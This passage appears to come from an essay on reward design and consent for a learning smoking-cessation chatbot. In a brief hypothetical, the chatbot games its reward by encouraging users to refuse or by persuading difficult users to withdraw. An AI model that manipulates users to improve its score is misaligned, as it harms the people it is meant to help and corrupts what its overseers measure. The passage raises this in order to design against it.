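Rewarding verified quitting would count this conversation as a failure, just as rewarding promises would. If an informed refusal earned the same reward as quitting, the chatbot might learn to encourage refusals, because they are easier to obtain. It would be safer to ask users at the start what they want, train only on conversations with those who want help quitting, and let them change their minds. Developers would exclude the conversations of users who withdrew, so these wouldn't count for or against the chatbot. They would also have to track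 how many users withdrew, because the chatbot could otherwise improve its score by persuading difficult users to do so.

Users and experts can also agree on the goal but disagree about how to reach it. Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*, note that health professionals and clients often have different ideas about what people need to learn before they quit. Clients may not do the activities if a virtual coach follows only the experts, but they may miss something they need if it follows only their own views. The researchers therefore built both views into the model that chooses the activities.

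Someone who agrees to get help with quitting hasn't necessarily agreed to random changes in the chatbot's replies, or to having their messages used to influence other people. Participants in a trial can agree to these things in advance. A company whose product keeps learning would have to ask its users too, and offer those who say no the same help from a version that doesn't learn from them.
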